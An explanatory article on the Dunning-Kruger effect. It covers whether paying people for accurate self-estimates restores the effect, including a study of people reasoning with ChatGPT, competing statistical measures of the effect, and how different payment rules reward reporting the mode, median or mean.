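# Paying for accurate self-assessment: does it bring back the Dunning-Kruger effect in reasoning tasks?

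## The Dunning-Kruger effect and two ways motivation could matter

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people who score low on a test to overestimate their scores more than people who score high. The psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger described it in 1999. Researchers have since reported it among medical students, laboratory technicians and gun owners, on tasks ranging from class exams to questions about firearm safety.

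Psychologists still disagree about what causes the Dunning-Kruger effect, but one possibility is motivation. People who do badly on a test may be able to judge their performance well enough but have no reason to try, or they may prefer to give a flattering number. To test this, researchers have offered people money for accurate estimates of their own scores. A study published in 2026 reported that the effect had disappeared among people who reasoned with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. If those people were just not keeping track of how well they were doing, paying them for accurate estimates might bring the effect back.

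In a typical study, a person answers 20 multiple-choice logic questions, gets no feedback, and then estimates how many she got right. If she says 14 and the true number is 10, she has overestimated her score by 4. The experimenter collects estimates from a few dozen or a few hundred people, sorts the people by true score, and compares the errors of the lowest scorers with those of the highest.

### What Kruger and Dunning found

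Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, gave 45 Cornell undergraduates 20 questions from a preparation guide for the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the entrance exam for American law schools. Afterwards, each student estimated how their general logical ability ranked among their classmates, how their test score ranked, and how many questions they had answered correctly. The rankings were percentiles, with 50 meaning average and 99 meaning the top.

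The eleven students in the lowest-scoring quarter scored, on average, at the 12th percentile, but they placed their logical ability at the 68th and their test score at the 62nd. They thought they had answered 14.2 questions correctly but had answered 9.6. Students in the top quarter underestimated themselves. Their scores put them at the 86th percentile, but they guessed the 68th, and they estimated 14.0 correct answers when they had 16.9.

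The two estimates of the raw score, 14.2 and 14.0, are almost the same number. Students with very different results gave the same answer to the question of how they had done. Nor was the class as a whole boastful about its raw scores: the average estimate was 13.3 and the average score 12.9. What was missing was much of a connection between the two. The correlations between students' scores and their three estimates ran from .05 to .19, too weak to distinguish from zero in a group of this size. (Critics have made a good deal of this, since estimates that barely follow scores will make the lowest scorers look overconfident more or less automatically.)

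The pattern also appeared on other material. On a 20-item grammar test with 84 students, the lowest quarter estimated 12.9 correct answers but scored 9.2, while the top quarter was about right, estimating 16.9 and scoring 16.4. The most extreme case came from ten puzzles in which 140 students chose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. The lowest quarter solved 0.3 of the ten on average but believed they had solved 5.5.

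Kruger and Dunning's explanation is now called the dual-burden account. Its premise is that in some domains, people need the same skill to produce a right answer as to recognise one. In their example, someone who does not know a grammar rule will get the sentence wrong and also fail to notice the mistake. Because people generally choose the answer that seems best to them, a weak student will count her wrong answers as correct and so overestimate her performance.

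For direct evidence, Kruger and Dunning asked students from the top and bottom quarters of the grammar test to grade five of their classmates' papers. The top quarter's grades correlated .66 with the true scores, compared with .37 for the bottom quarter's. They also found that training students in logic improved their self-assessments.

Kruger and Dunning limit their account to tasks where knowing how to do something amounts to being good at it. Golf is different, because a golfer can understand the swing perfectly, still hit a bad shot, and know it was bad. The account also requires that people know enough to come up with a plausible answer, which is why hardly anyone overestimates their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs.

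*Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) tested the dual-burden account on 151 people, who solved visual pattern puzzles and rated their confidence after each of 90 of them. Poor performers were less confident than good performers, as they should have been. Their confidence was a less reliable guide to which answers were right, but this contributed almost nothing to the Dunning-Kruger pattern, which came overwhelmingly from the differences in scores. McIntosh and colleagues concluded that they had refuted the account. Nobody in this dispute denies that the pattern appears in the data, which is a good reason to use "Dunning-Kruger effect" for the pattern alone and not for any explanation of it.

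### Score or rank, and payment for what

The 1999 results mix two kinds of error, which Moore and Healy gave separate names in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008). Overestimation means thinking one's score is higher than it is, as when a student believes she got five questions right on a ten-item quiz but got three. Overplacement means overrating one's rank among other people, as when a student believes she came first in the class but half the class beat her.

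These sound like two symptoms of the same vanity, and researchers have often treated them that way. Moore and Healy showed that they can run in opposite directions. Their explanation is that people have imperfect information about their own performance and even worse information about everyone else's. Where information is poor, a sensible person leans on what she expected beforehand. In their model her estimate is a weighted average:

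estimate = α × (score expected beforehand) + (1 − α) × (gut feeling after the test)

Here α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the gut feeling is less reliable. She has no such gut feeling about other people's scores, so her estimate of them stays even closer to the prior expectation.

People can misjudge both their scores and how they compare with others without being vain. Suppose a student expects everyone, including herself, to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz. The quiz is very hard, and everyone gets 2. She might guess 3 for herself and 4 for the others, which overestimates her score but places her below people who did just as well. If the quiz is very easy and everyone gets 8, she might guess 7 for herself and 6 for the others, which underestimates her score but places her above people who did just as well.

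The Dunning-Kruger effect looks worse when people estimate their rank than when they estimate their score. On the 1999 logic test, the lowest quarter were off by 50 percentile points in rank and by 4.6 questions out of 20 in score. An article in Scientific American called the raw estimates "not terrible self-assessment by either group". An error in rank can also come from misjudging other people. Kruger and Dunning thought their top scorers had made this mistake, because they found the test manageable and assumed their classmates had too. When top scorers on the grammar test saw five classmates' papers, they raised their estimates of their own rank but didn't change their estimates of their raw score. Asking people to estimate their own score, and paying them for accuracy, is therefore a cleaner test of self-assessment than doing the same with rank.

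Many experiments pay people for correct answers, which doesn't reward accurate self-assessment. Someone who gets 10 questions right earns the same amount whether she thinks she got 10 or 14. Paying for correct answers may also make people work harder on the test, which changes the scores they are supposed to estimate.

An accuracy payment depends on how close the estimate comes to the actual score. Someone who scored 10 or 17 loses money by guessing 14, while someone who did very badly and knows it can collect the full amount. One experiment in *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) gave competitors at a shooting event a quiz on gun safety. The researchers told them explicitly that they did not care how many answers were right, only whether people's confidence matched their results.

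### The unwillingness hypothesis

Ehrlinger's group, which included both Dunning and Kruger, was responding to an obvious objection to the dual-burden account. Perhaps the low scorers are able to judge themselves and unwilling to do it. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Low scorers have a fair idea of how badly they did, or could form one with a little effort.
2. A bad result is unpleasant to admit, whether to oneself or to the experimenter, and so the people with the worst results have the most to gain from a rosy answer.
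3. High scorers have little to cover up. They may even shade their estimates downwards out of modesty.
4. In an ordinary experiment nothing pulls the other way, because a wrong estimate costs nothing.

If all four hold, low motivation to be accurate produces the Dunning-Kruger effect, and an accuracy payment should shrink the effect or, if large enough, remove it. Low scorers should lower their estimates, and high scorers may raise theirs a little, because flattering themselves or being modest would now reduce their payment.

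In a second version, people don't flatter themselves but don't care whether their estimates are accurate. *Dunning–Kruger effects in reasoning*, a 2017 paper on a short test of reflective thinking, is consistent with this version. It concludes that people are biased partly because they are "either unaware of or indifferent to" their own bias. An indifferent person asked for her score might give a number that seems normal for that kind of test. If everyone thinks a normal score is about 14, the estimates will look much as they did in 1999, with low scorers guessing too high and high scorers guessing too low. Payment would increase effort in this version and candour in the first, but the prediction is the same.

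The hypothesis deserves a serious test because Kruger and Dunning granted in 1999 that motivational biases probably play some role in people's inflated views of themselves, and because money often improves judgment. Ehrlinger and colleagues cite Camerer and Hogarth, who reviewed 74 studies and argued that financial incentives make people worry less about how they come across and work harder to find the right answer.

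The argument depends on its first premise, which is false under the dual-burden account. If low scorers cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones, they won't know how many they got right, even if the offer of money makes them want to give the right number. Ehrlinger and colleagues therefore predicted that payment would have no noticeable effect on how accurately people estimated their performance, and in particular that it would not help the lowest scorers.

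If payment did not change people's estimates, however, that would support the dual-burden account less than it may seem. The sum might be too small to matter, or people might doubt that they would receive it. A rival explanation is that everyone, skilled or not, is bad at estimating their own performance and tends to guess too high, which payment would not fix either. The result would therefore count against the unwillingness hypothesis but would not decide between the other explanations.

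Results could also mislead if payment does change people's estimates. Suppose it lowers every student's estimate of their score by two questions. Students would overestimate less on average, but the difference in overestimation between low and high scorers would not change. A test of the Dunning-Kruger effect therefore has to check whether payment changes low scorers' estimates more than high scorers' estimates.

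### The inattention hypothesis, and why anyone speaks of restoring the effect

The question of bringing back the Dunning-Kruger effect arose when *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) reported that the effect was absent in the first of its two experiments. The paper is the preprint of an article that, according to Live Science's *The more that people use AI*, appeared in the February 2026 issue of *Computers in Human Behavior*. In that experiment, 246 people worked through 20 LSAT logic problems with ChatGPT open beside the questions, and they overestimated their scores by about four points on average. The conclusion that the effect was absent depends on a statistical model. In a plain comparison, the lowest-scoring quarter still overestimated more than the highest-scoring quarter.

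Fernandes and colleagues suspected that their participants had lacked the motivation to monitor their own performance. Many had pasted the questions into the chatbot and accepted its answers, and 145 of the 246 described relying on it heavily and without much scrutiny. The researchers therefore recruited 500 new people, half to work with ChatGPT and half without, and promised them extra money for accurate estimates of their own performance. They wrote that the Dunning-Kruger effect "could resurface" if the payment led people to monitor themselves.

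The reasoning behind this, which one can call the inattention hypothesis, goes roughly as follows:

1. Better reasoners know more about which of their answers are right. With a chatbot at hand, that includes noticing when its answer is a bad one.
2. This advantage affects people's estimates only if they use it, by checking answers and keeping some running sense of how the test is going.
3. When a chatbot supplies the answers, people at every level of skill stop doing that. They assume that the answers are good, and everyone's estimate comes out too high by a similar amount.
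4. An accuracy payment gives them a reason to start again.

Low motivation produces the Dunning-Kruger effect under the unwillingness hypothesis, but here it hides the effect, so payment should make it reappear. Once paid, stronger reasoners would look harder, catch some of the chatbot's mistakes, and lower their estimates towards the truth. Weaker reasoners would look just as hard but find fewer mistakes. The gap between the two groups would widen because the high scorers had become better at assessing themselves, so the effect's return would mean that some people's self-knowledge had improved and nobody's had worsened.

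The predictions, laid side by side:

| | Low scorers, unpaid | High scorers, unpaid | Low scorers, paid | High scorers, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unwillingness** (people working alone) | Far too high | About right or a little low | Close to right | Close to right |
| **Dual-burden account** (people working alone) | Far too high | About right or a little low | Still far too high | Little changed |
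| **Inattention** (people working with AI) | Too high | Too high by a similar amount | Still too high | Close to right |

The explanations in the first two rows make the same prediction for unpaid participants. Giving logic tests to more students for course credit therefore cannot show whether low scorers are unwilling or unable to assess themselves accurately, which is the reason to offer money for accurate estimates.

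The third row concerns a different situation, so it could be right whichever of the other two is right. But it borrows from the dual-burden account the ideas that skill brings self-knowledge and that differences in self-knowledge shape the pattern of estimates. Someone persuaded by McIntosh and colleagues would accept the first idea but reject the second. On their view, people could start paying close attention again without changing the pattern much, because differences in self-knowledge never produced it.

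Testing the inattention hypothesis also requires a comparison group that the first ChatGPT experiment lacked. Its figures for people without AI came from an earlier study by other researchers, who had not paid anyone for accuracy. If Fernandes and colleagues had paid only the new ChatGPT users, any difference from those older figures could have come from the money or from the chatbot, so half of their 500 recruits worked alone, under the same promise of extra pay. Paying both groups also allowed the researchers to test whether lack of effort explains why people overestimate themselves, with or without a chatbot. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes the purpose of the bonus as ruling out that people "were simply not trying hard enough to be self-aware".

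## Choosing a measure of the effect

Researchers testing whether payment brings back the Dunning-Kruger effect can choose from at least three measures of the effect, which can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. One example is the first experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, in which 246 ChatGPT users received no payment for accuracy.

The simplest measure is the quartile gap, which is the average overestimation in the lowest-scoring quarter minus the average overestimation in the highest-scoring quarter. The lowest scorers got 10.8 of the 20 questions right and estimated 15.3, so they overestimated by 4.5. The highest scorers got 16 right and estimated 17.7, so they overestimated by 1.7. The gap was therefore 2.8 questions.

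Another measure is the slope, the amount by which estimates rise for each extra point of score. A slope of 1 would mean that estimates rose as much as scores, and the figures in the paper imply a slope of about 0.4. The effect was present by either measure and disappeared only in the statistical model that Fernandes and colleagues preferred, which separates general optimism from a weak link between skill and estimates.

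Payment could therefore "restore" the effect on one measure and leave it unchanged, or even shrink it, on another.

### The quartile gap

The quartile gap is easy to compute and explain. On Kruger and Dunning's logic test, it was 7.5 questions. But a large gap can appear even when low scorers are no worse than anyone else at judging themselves.

A hypothetical class of 40 students takes a test of 20 questions. The four quarters of the class, ranked by score, average 6, 9, 11 and 14, so the class averages 10. None of the students has any idea how they did, so when the experimenter asks them to estimate their scores, each draws a number from a hat. These numbers average 10.

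Everyone in this class is equally bad at judging her own score, but the bottom quarter overestimates by 4 on average and the top quarter underestimates by 4, so the quartile gap is 8. A second hat holds slips with higher scores, which average 13. The table shows the average overestimation in each quarter for both hats, and for a class in which everyone knows her exact score and adds 3 to it.

| | Scored 6 | Scored 9 | Scored 11 | Scored 14 | Quartile gap |
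|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slips averaging 10** | +4 | +1 | −1 | −4 | 8 |
| **Slips averaging 13** | +7 | +4 | +2 | −1 | 8 |
| **True score plus 3** | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 | 0 |

The first row is regression to the mean. When two measures go together only loosely, people who are extreme on one will on average be less extreme on the other. A group picked for its very low scores will have estimates closer to the middle, and the same goes for a group picked for its very high scores. The flattering slips add the better-than-average tendency, people's habit of rating themselves above average. Together they produce the lopsided pattern of 1999, with large overestimates at the bottom and small underestimates at the top. (The nearly identical estimates from the bottom and top quarters of Kruger and Dunning's logic students are roughly what one would expect from a hat.)

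Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, made this criticism first. (Krueger is Joachim Krueger, not the Justin Kruger of the original study.) They repeated the experiment with estimates of rank, and none of the third variables they tested explained why low scorers misjudged themselves. They argued that regression and the better-than-average tendency were enough to explain the pattern. When they statistically removed either one, the errors of low and high scorers were no longer lopsided. The table shows why. Removing the optimism turns the second row into the first, where the errors at the two ends are the same size. Removing the regression turns it into the third, where everyone is wrong by the same amount.

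Newer data support the idea. Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Study Report*, gave intelligence tasks to 1,817 Americans and asked how they would rank among 100 people. The lowest-scoring quarter put themselves at the 63rd percentile and the highest at the 70th. The researchers then simulated people who placed themselves closer to the average than they were and added 6 IQ points for optimism. The simulated trend line almost exactly matched the real one.

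McIntosh and colleagues found two different patterns of error in the same 151 people, depending on whether they estimated their rank or their score. Participants were optimistic about their rank, placing themselves at the 58th percentile on average, and the familiar Dunning-Kruger pattern appeared. They were pessimistic about their scores, estimating 62 on average when they actually averaged 78, on a scale where 0 meant chance and 100 meant perfection. On this measure, the underestimation at the top was larger than the overestimation at the bottom. A person's insight into a set of puzzles can hardly depend on which question the experimenter asks afterwards, so the asymmetry seems to come from participants' general optimism or pessimism.

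Another weakness of the quartile gap is that it depends on how far apart the scores are, which matters a good deal when people use AI. Suppose a chatbot raises the bottom quarter of the imaginary class to 12 and the top quarter to 15, while the students still draw slips. The gap falls from 8 to 3, though nobody's self-knowledge has changed.

More than half of the ChatGPT users scored 14, 15 or 16, and none scored higher. So many scores were tied that Fernandes and colleagues could not divide the users into equal quarters. The lowest "quarter" had 110 people and the highest had 22, all of whom scored 16.

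### The slope of estimates on scores

The slope gets around the problem of compressed scores. To find it, one plots each person as a dot, with the actual score along the bottom and the estimate up the side, and fits a straight line. Drawing slips from a hat gives a slope of 0. At any slope below 1, low scorers overestimate more than high scorers, or underestimate less. If the dots lie roughly along a line, the two measures are related in a simple way:

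quartile gap ≈ (1 − slope) × (top quarter's average score − bottom quarter's average score)

In 1999 the quarters were 7.3 questions apart and the slope between them was about 0, which gives a gap of about 7.3. Among the ChatGPT users the quarters were 5.2 questions apart and the slope was about 0.4, which gives a gap of about 3.1. Both figures are close to the actual gaps of 7.5 and 2.8. So the gap was smaller with ChatGPT partly because the scores were closer together and partly because estimates followed scores more closely than in 1999.

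Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) point out in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* that people often confuse the slope with the correlation. The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the spread of the estimates and divided by the spread of the scores. For the ChatGPT users this is 0.32 × 3.72 / 2.88, or 0.41. If every student reported a number halfway between her score and 10, the correlation would be 1 and the slope would be 0.5. These students would know precisely how they had done but be reluctant to give an extreme answer. Payment might remove that reluctance and raise the slope to 1 without improving anyone's self-knowledge.

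#### Luck in the test

A slope below 1 can also come from luck. A student who knows the answers to 8 questions and guesses the other 12, each with five options, will gain 2.4 points from guessing on average, so 10 is a sensible estimate of her score. Her insight is the same however the guesses turn out, but she counts as a low scorer who overestimated if she gets 8 and as a high scorer who underestimated if she gets 13.

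The problem arises because the experimenter uses the same score to sort people by ability and to work out how wrong their self-assessments were. The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* calls this "double dipping". Greenberg and Cobeta simulated people who knew their own skill perfectly and found that an apparent Dunning-Kruger effect grew as the test became noisier. Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, showed that measurement error can make low performers look overconfident even if skill and overconfidence are unrelated.

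Luck in test scores flattens the slope. The usual remedy is a reliability correction, which divides the observed slope by the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill rather than luck. The result estimates what the slope would be without luck. If the observed slope is 0.3 and the reliability is 0.75, the corrected slope is 0.4. The correction makes low scorers' self-assessments look somewhat more accurate, but a slope of 0.3 would rise to 1 only if the test's reliability were as low as 0.3.

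In reply to Krueger and Mueller, Kruger and Dunning reanalysed their own original data and concluded that regression to the mean did not adequately explain the results. Ehrlinger and colleagues later corrected for measurement error in new studies, many of them in real-world settings, and again supported the dual-burden account. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, judge that this exchange helped establish that the effect is more than a statistical artefact. Defenders of the effect feel that critics have overlooked this work. For example, a reply in The Psychologist complained that a sceptical article had cited Krueger and Mueller but ignored work that contradicted them.

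Another remedy is to measure skill and overestimation on different questions. McIntosh and colleagues sorted people by their results on 48 puzzles and then measured overestimation on 90 others. Less skilled people still overestimated more, with a correlation between skill and overestimation of −0.43 for scores and −0.57 for ranks. So luck in the test exaggerates the Dunning-Kruger effect but does not create all of it.

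Neither remedy solves the problem of students who draw their estimates from a hat. Their slope would still be 0 on a perfectly reliable test, because the noise is in their estimates, not their scores. The replies to Krueger and Mueller dealt with luck in the scores, but they did not show that low scorers' estimates are noisier than other people's, which the dual-burden account requires.

#### The ends of the scale

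Magnus and Peresetsky have a different explanation, based on the fact that nobody can score below 0% or above 100%. A student who usually gets 95 out of 100 has little room to overestimate their score and plenty of room to underestimate it, while the reverse is true for a student near the bottom.

Magnus and Peresetsky's data come from 665 economics students in Moscow. Halfway through a statistics exam, each student predicted her grade out of 100, and a prediction within 3 points of the actual grade earned her one extra point. The usual pattern appeared despite this reward for accuracy, which was in marks instead of money. Magnus and Peresetsky used only the second of the year's three exams because, by the third, many students were using the bonus to pass the course. The pass mark was 25, so a student who earned 24 could pass by predicting a grade between 21 and 27.

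In Magnus and Peresetsky's model, a prediction is the student's actual grade plus a random error, and predictions that would fall outside the scale move back inside it. They report a near-perfect fit and conclude that the effect "does not reflect human nature". That conclusion seems too strong. The average grade was about 40, far from either end of the scale, and the students' errors had a standard deviation of 13 points. When they estimated the size of the errors from the predictions, they got a similar figure, but their curve fitted less well for the stronger students. They got the near-perfect fit only by assuming errors with a standard deviation of about 30, more than twice the students' actual figure.

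The limits of the scale matter more on a 20-question test taken with ChatGPT, where the average estimate was 16.5. Someone who scored 16 could overestimate by at most 4 questions, while someone who scored 10 could overestimate by up to 10, so the low scorer would have more room to overestimate even if both felt equally optimistic.

### Separating bias from noise

This was roughly the worry that led Fernandes and colleagues to their model. They noted that a quartile gap could arise from a general upward bias alone, and they wanted to count something as a Dunning-Kruger effect only if bias was not the whole story. The model, which they adapted from a tutorial by Nathaniel Haines, has two lines:

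actual score ~ Binomial(20, Φ(θ))

estimated score ~ Binomial(20, Φ((θ + b) / σ))

Here θ is a person's skill, which nobody observes directly. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(−1) is 0.16. "Binomial(20, Φ(θ))" means that the person's score behaves like the number of heads in 20 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability Φ(θ). Someone with a skill of 0 will get 10 of the 20 questions right on average.

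The model treats the estimate as a second set of 20 tosses with a different coin. The bias parameter b shifts everyone's view of their own skill upwards. The noise parameter σ divides the result, so a larger σ draws everyone's estimate towards 10 out of 20. Fernandes and colleagues treat an estimate of 20 as censored, meaning "20 or more", because someone who felt even more confident could not give a higher number. They infer a Dunning-Kruger effect only when b is above 0 and σ is above 1.

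Suppose b is 0.6. The table shows the average results for a weak, a middling and a strong participant, first with σ at 1 and then at 1.5.

| Skill (θ) | Actual score | Estimate, σ = 1 | Overestimation | Estimate, σ = 1.5 | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.2 | 6.9 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 14.5 | 4.5 | 13.1 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 16.8 | 18.9 | 2.1 | 17.1 | 0.3 |

When σ is 1, everyone has the same bias, so there is no Dunning-Kruger effect under the rule of Fernandes and colleagues. But the weak participant still overestimates by 1.6 questions more than the strong one, again because of the limit of the scale. A shift of 0.6 in θ changes the estimate by 4.5 questions in the middle of the scale and by much less near the top, where only a few questions are left to add. When σ is 1.5, this difference between the participants grows to 4.4 questions.

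A researcher who counts questions will find an effect in both cases, while one who uses the model will find it only when σ is 1.5. Neither is wrong, because each tests whether optimism is constant, but on a different scale. The choice of scale depends partly on what the researcher wants to know. The model is better for learning whether weak and strong participants share the same bias. Counting questions is closer to what participants experience, since any bonus depends on questions and not on θ.

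The choice of measure affects what payment appears to do. Suppose an accuracy payment makes everyone less optimistic, so that b falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while σ stays at 1. The weak participant now overestimates by 1.7 questions and the strong one by 1.2. In terms of the model, there is no Dunning-Kruger effect before or after the payment. But the difference between the two participants, measured in questions, has fallen from 1.6 to 0.4, so a researcher using that measure would naturally conclude that payment had nearly removed the effect.

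In another case, the model's rule disagrees with the other measures. When b is 0 and σ is 1.5, the weak participant overestimates by 1.9 questions and the strong one underestimates by 1.9. Low scorers overestimate more than high scorers, but by that rule this is not a Dunning-Kruger effect because b is not above 0.

#### How the slope can be 0.4 when σ is about 1

For the unpaid ChatGPT users, σ was very close to 1, which suggests no loosening, even though their estimates rose by only 0.4 for each point of score. The ceiling explains part of this, and the model's assumption that scores contain a lot of luck explains the rest.

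A binomial model gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation in scores was luck. For a group averaging 13 out of 20, it attributes a variance of about 4.6 to luck (20 × 0.65 × 0.35). The ChatGPT users' scores had a variance of 8.3, so by this estimate more than half of the variation among them was luck, and the reliability of their scores was only about 0.45. Dividing the slope of 0.41 by 0.45 gives about 0.9, close to the slope expected when people's estimates keep pace with their skill.

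The binomial formula probably overstates the role of luck, because it treats every answer as independent and equally likely to be right. People who paste the same question into the same chatbot will often get the same answer, right or wrong. ChatGPT on its own got 68% of the questions right. If each of its users' answers had independently had a 68% chance of being right, about 20 of the 246 users would have scored 17 or more, but none did. With less luck in the scores, the corrected slope would be lower than 0.9, and the case for a σ of 1 would be weaker. So whether the effect disappears among ChatGPT users depends partly on an assumption that suits people working alone better than people copying from a chatbot.

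### Whether a high σ shows poor self-knowledge in low scorers

Fernandes and colleagues describe σ as reflecting a lack of information about one's own skill. Each group has a single σ, which applies to its weakest and strongest members alike, so a high σ means that estimates follow skill weakly in the group as a whole. A σ above 1 is therefore not evidence that low scorers in particular lack information about their own skill.

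This fits poorly with the inattention hypothesis, under which payment restores the effect by making strong reasoners better judges of themselves. In the model, the effect returns when σ rises above 1. In the table, raising σ from 1 to 1.5 reduces the strong participant's error from 2.1 questions to 0.3 and increases the weak participant's from 3.7 to 4.7. This change could be described as strong reasoners getting better at judging themselves or as everyone's estimates becoming less closely tied to skill, and we can't tell from the value of σ alone which description is right.

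Showing that low scorers are worse judges of themselves requires a measure that changes with the score. Danvers, in *What Replication Couldn't Tell Us*, simulated data in which the dual-burden account was true and found two signs of it. The points were more scattered around the fitted line at some skill levels than at others, and the line had a bend. Neither a slope below 1 nor a quartile gap is a sign of the dual burden.

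Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski looked for both signs in a sample from the general public, testing whether the scatter changed with ability and whether a curve fitted better than a straight line. According to Magnus and Peresetsky, these tests gave much less evidence for the Dunning-Kruger effect than the original study had. Gignac and Zajenkowski called the effect "(mostly) a statistical artefact" in the title of their 2020 paper.

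#### A search for the bend in large samples

Jansen and colleagues carried out a much larger search for the bend. Fernandes and colleagues took their first figures for people without AI from that study. Jansen and colleagues began with a model of a rational person who, as in Moore and Healy's model, combines her evidence with what she believed beforehand. In Jansen and colleagues' model, the evidence is her view, after each question, of whether she got it right.

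The model's parameter ε is the probability that the test-taker misjudges whether a single answer was right. If ε is 0, she always knows, and if it is 0.5, she is guessing. Even with ε at 0, simulated low scorers overestimated themselves a little and high scorers underestimated themselves, because their earlier beliefs still influenced their estimates. Raising ε for everyone flattened the line relating estimated to actual performance. Making people more optimistic beforehand moved the whole line up.

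None of this requires low scorers to be worse judges. To represent the dual-burden account, Jansen and colleagues let ε depend on the score:

ε = ε₀ − α × (share of questions answered correctly)

If α is 0, everyone is equally good at recognising their own errors. A positive α means that low scorers are worse at this, and the line bends so that they overestimate themselves the most.

The researchers then gave versions of Kruger and Dunning's tests to people recruited online, and analysed 3,515 participants on grammar and 3,543 on logic. The model with a positive α fitted the data better on both tests, even after a penalty for the extra parameter. In the best-fitting version for logic, ε fell from 0.5 for someone with no correct answers to 0.35 for someone with a perfect score, and in grammar it fell from 0.45 to 0.35.

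This is probably the best evidence that low scorers are less able to tell whether they were right. It also suggests that the difference is modest, since by these figures even a perfect scorer would misjudge about a third of her answers. Letting ε depend on the score reduced the model's squared error by only 1.6% on the logic test and 1.0% on the grammar test. Most of the overestimation by low scorers would remain if ε were the same for everyone.

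Jansen and colleagues also plotted their results by quarters, as Kruger and Dunning had, and the two versions of the model became almost impossible to tell apart because four averages are too few to show a slight bend. Even individual data require a very large sample. In simulations run beforehand with 4,000 people per study, the version with a positive α did better 85% of the time for grammar and 82% for logic. The paid experiment by Fernandes and colleagues had 245 people with ChatGPT and 207 without, so it had little chance of detecting a bend of this size, whatever effect the payment had.

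#### Confidence in single answers

Ratings of confidence in single answers measure more directly what each person knows about their own performance. McIntosh and colleagues distinguish two things that such ratings can measure. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates her correct answers from her wrong ones. Metacognitive efficiency compares this with how well she could have separated them, given her understanding of the puzzles.

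Low scorers had lower sensitivity, which correlated 0.66 with performance, but their efficiency was no lower than anyone else's. Someone who cannot see the pattern in a puzzle has little information for choosing an answer and equally little for rating her confidence in it, but she uses the information she has well.

McIntosh and colleagues and Jansen and colleagues both found that low scorers misjudge more of their answers, but they differ over whether this causes the Dunning-Kruger pattern. McIntosh and colleagues used a path analysis, which divides the correlation between skill and overestimation into the parts that run through other variables. For estimates of scores, the part that ran through test performance was −0.45, while the part that ran through sensitivity was +0.15, which works slightly against the pattern. Performance plays a large role partly because overestimation is calculated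 as the estimate minus the performance score. McIntosh and colleagues accept this and regard it as the explanation of the effect. Estimates vary little with performance, so subtracting a low score almost automatically produces an overestimate.

Fernandes and colleagues also collected confidence ratings after every question. Their unpaid ChatGPT users were only slightly able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, and this ability was unrelated to their scores, with a correlation of 0.03. If paying for accurate self-assessment makes strong reasoners monitor their work again, it should raise this correlation, whether or not it changes the quartile gap, the slope or σ.

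## Designing a payment that rewards honest estimates

Paying people to estimate their own scores reveals what they believe only if reporting that belief earns them the most money on average. Economists call a payment rule with this property incentive-compatible. Under such a rule, people who give dishonest estimates will still sometimes win money by luck.

Rewarding honest estimates of test scores is harder than it sounds, because people rarely have just one score in mind. A student who says she got "about 11" probably thinks that 9 and 12 are possible too. She has to reduce these possibilities to one number, and different payment rules reward different ways of doing so.

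### What each rule rewards

Suppose someone has just finished a 20-question test and thinks that her score is somewhere between 8 and 12, with these probabilities:

| Score | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Suppose also that these beliefs are accurate, so that people who hold them score 10.5 on average. She is unbiased, but the number she should report still depends on how the experimenter pays her.

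If she gets £5 for naming her exact score and nothing otherwise, she should say 12, which wins 30% of the time, compared with 25% for 11 and 20% for 10. An exact-match prize rewards people for reporting their most likely score (the mode). A researcher who compares her answer with the average score of people like her will conclude that she overestimates by 1.5 questions.

If she gets the £5 for coming within one question of her score, she should say 11. This covers scores of 10, 11 and 12, which together have a probability of 0.75. An answer of 12 would cover only 11 and 12. The best answer is now the centre of the most likely band of scores, and it depends on how wide the band is. With two questions of leeway on either side, she would say 10, which covers every score she thinks possible.

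The experimenter could instead start from £5 and take off £1 for each question her estimate is off by. She should again say 11, because moving from 10 to 11 brings her closer to the truth if she scored 11 or 12, which has a probability of 0.55, and further away otherwise. She shouldn't go up to 12, because that would bring her closer only if she scored 12. A penalty on absolute error therefore rewards reporting the median, the point where her score is about as likely to be higher as lower.

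The last possibility is a penalty on squared error, say 20 pence times the square of the error. An error of 4 now costs sixteen times as much as an error of 1, so she has to give more weight to the less likely low scores. This rule rewards her for reporting the mean of her possible scores, which is 10.5. Her average squared error is then 1.75, compared with 2 if she says 10 or 11 and 4 if she says 12.

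| Payment | What it rewards | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| Prize for an exact match | Most likely score | 12 |
| Prize for coming within 1 | Centre of the likeliest band | 11 |
| Penalty on absolute error | Median | 11 |
| Penalty on squared error | Mean | 10.5 |

The economist Paul Healy advises researchers to use the exact-match prize or, when there are many possible scores, the band. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, he objects to asking for the mean because it is a calculated quantity, "not a real thing", and because paying for it requires extra assumptions about how people treat risk. An exact-match prize also takes one sentence to explain.

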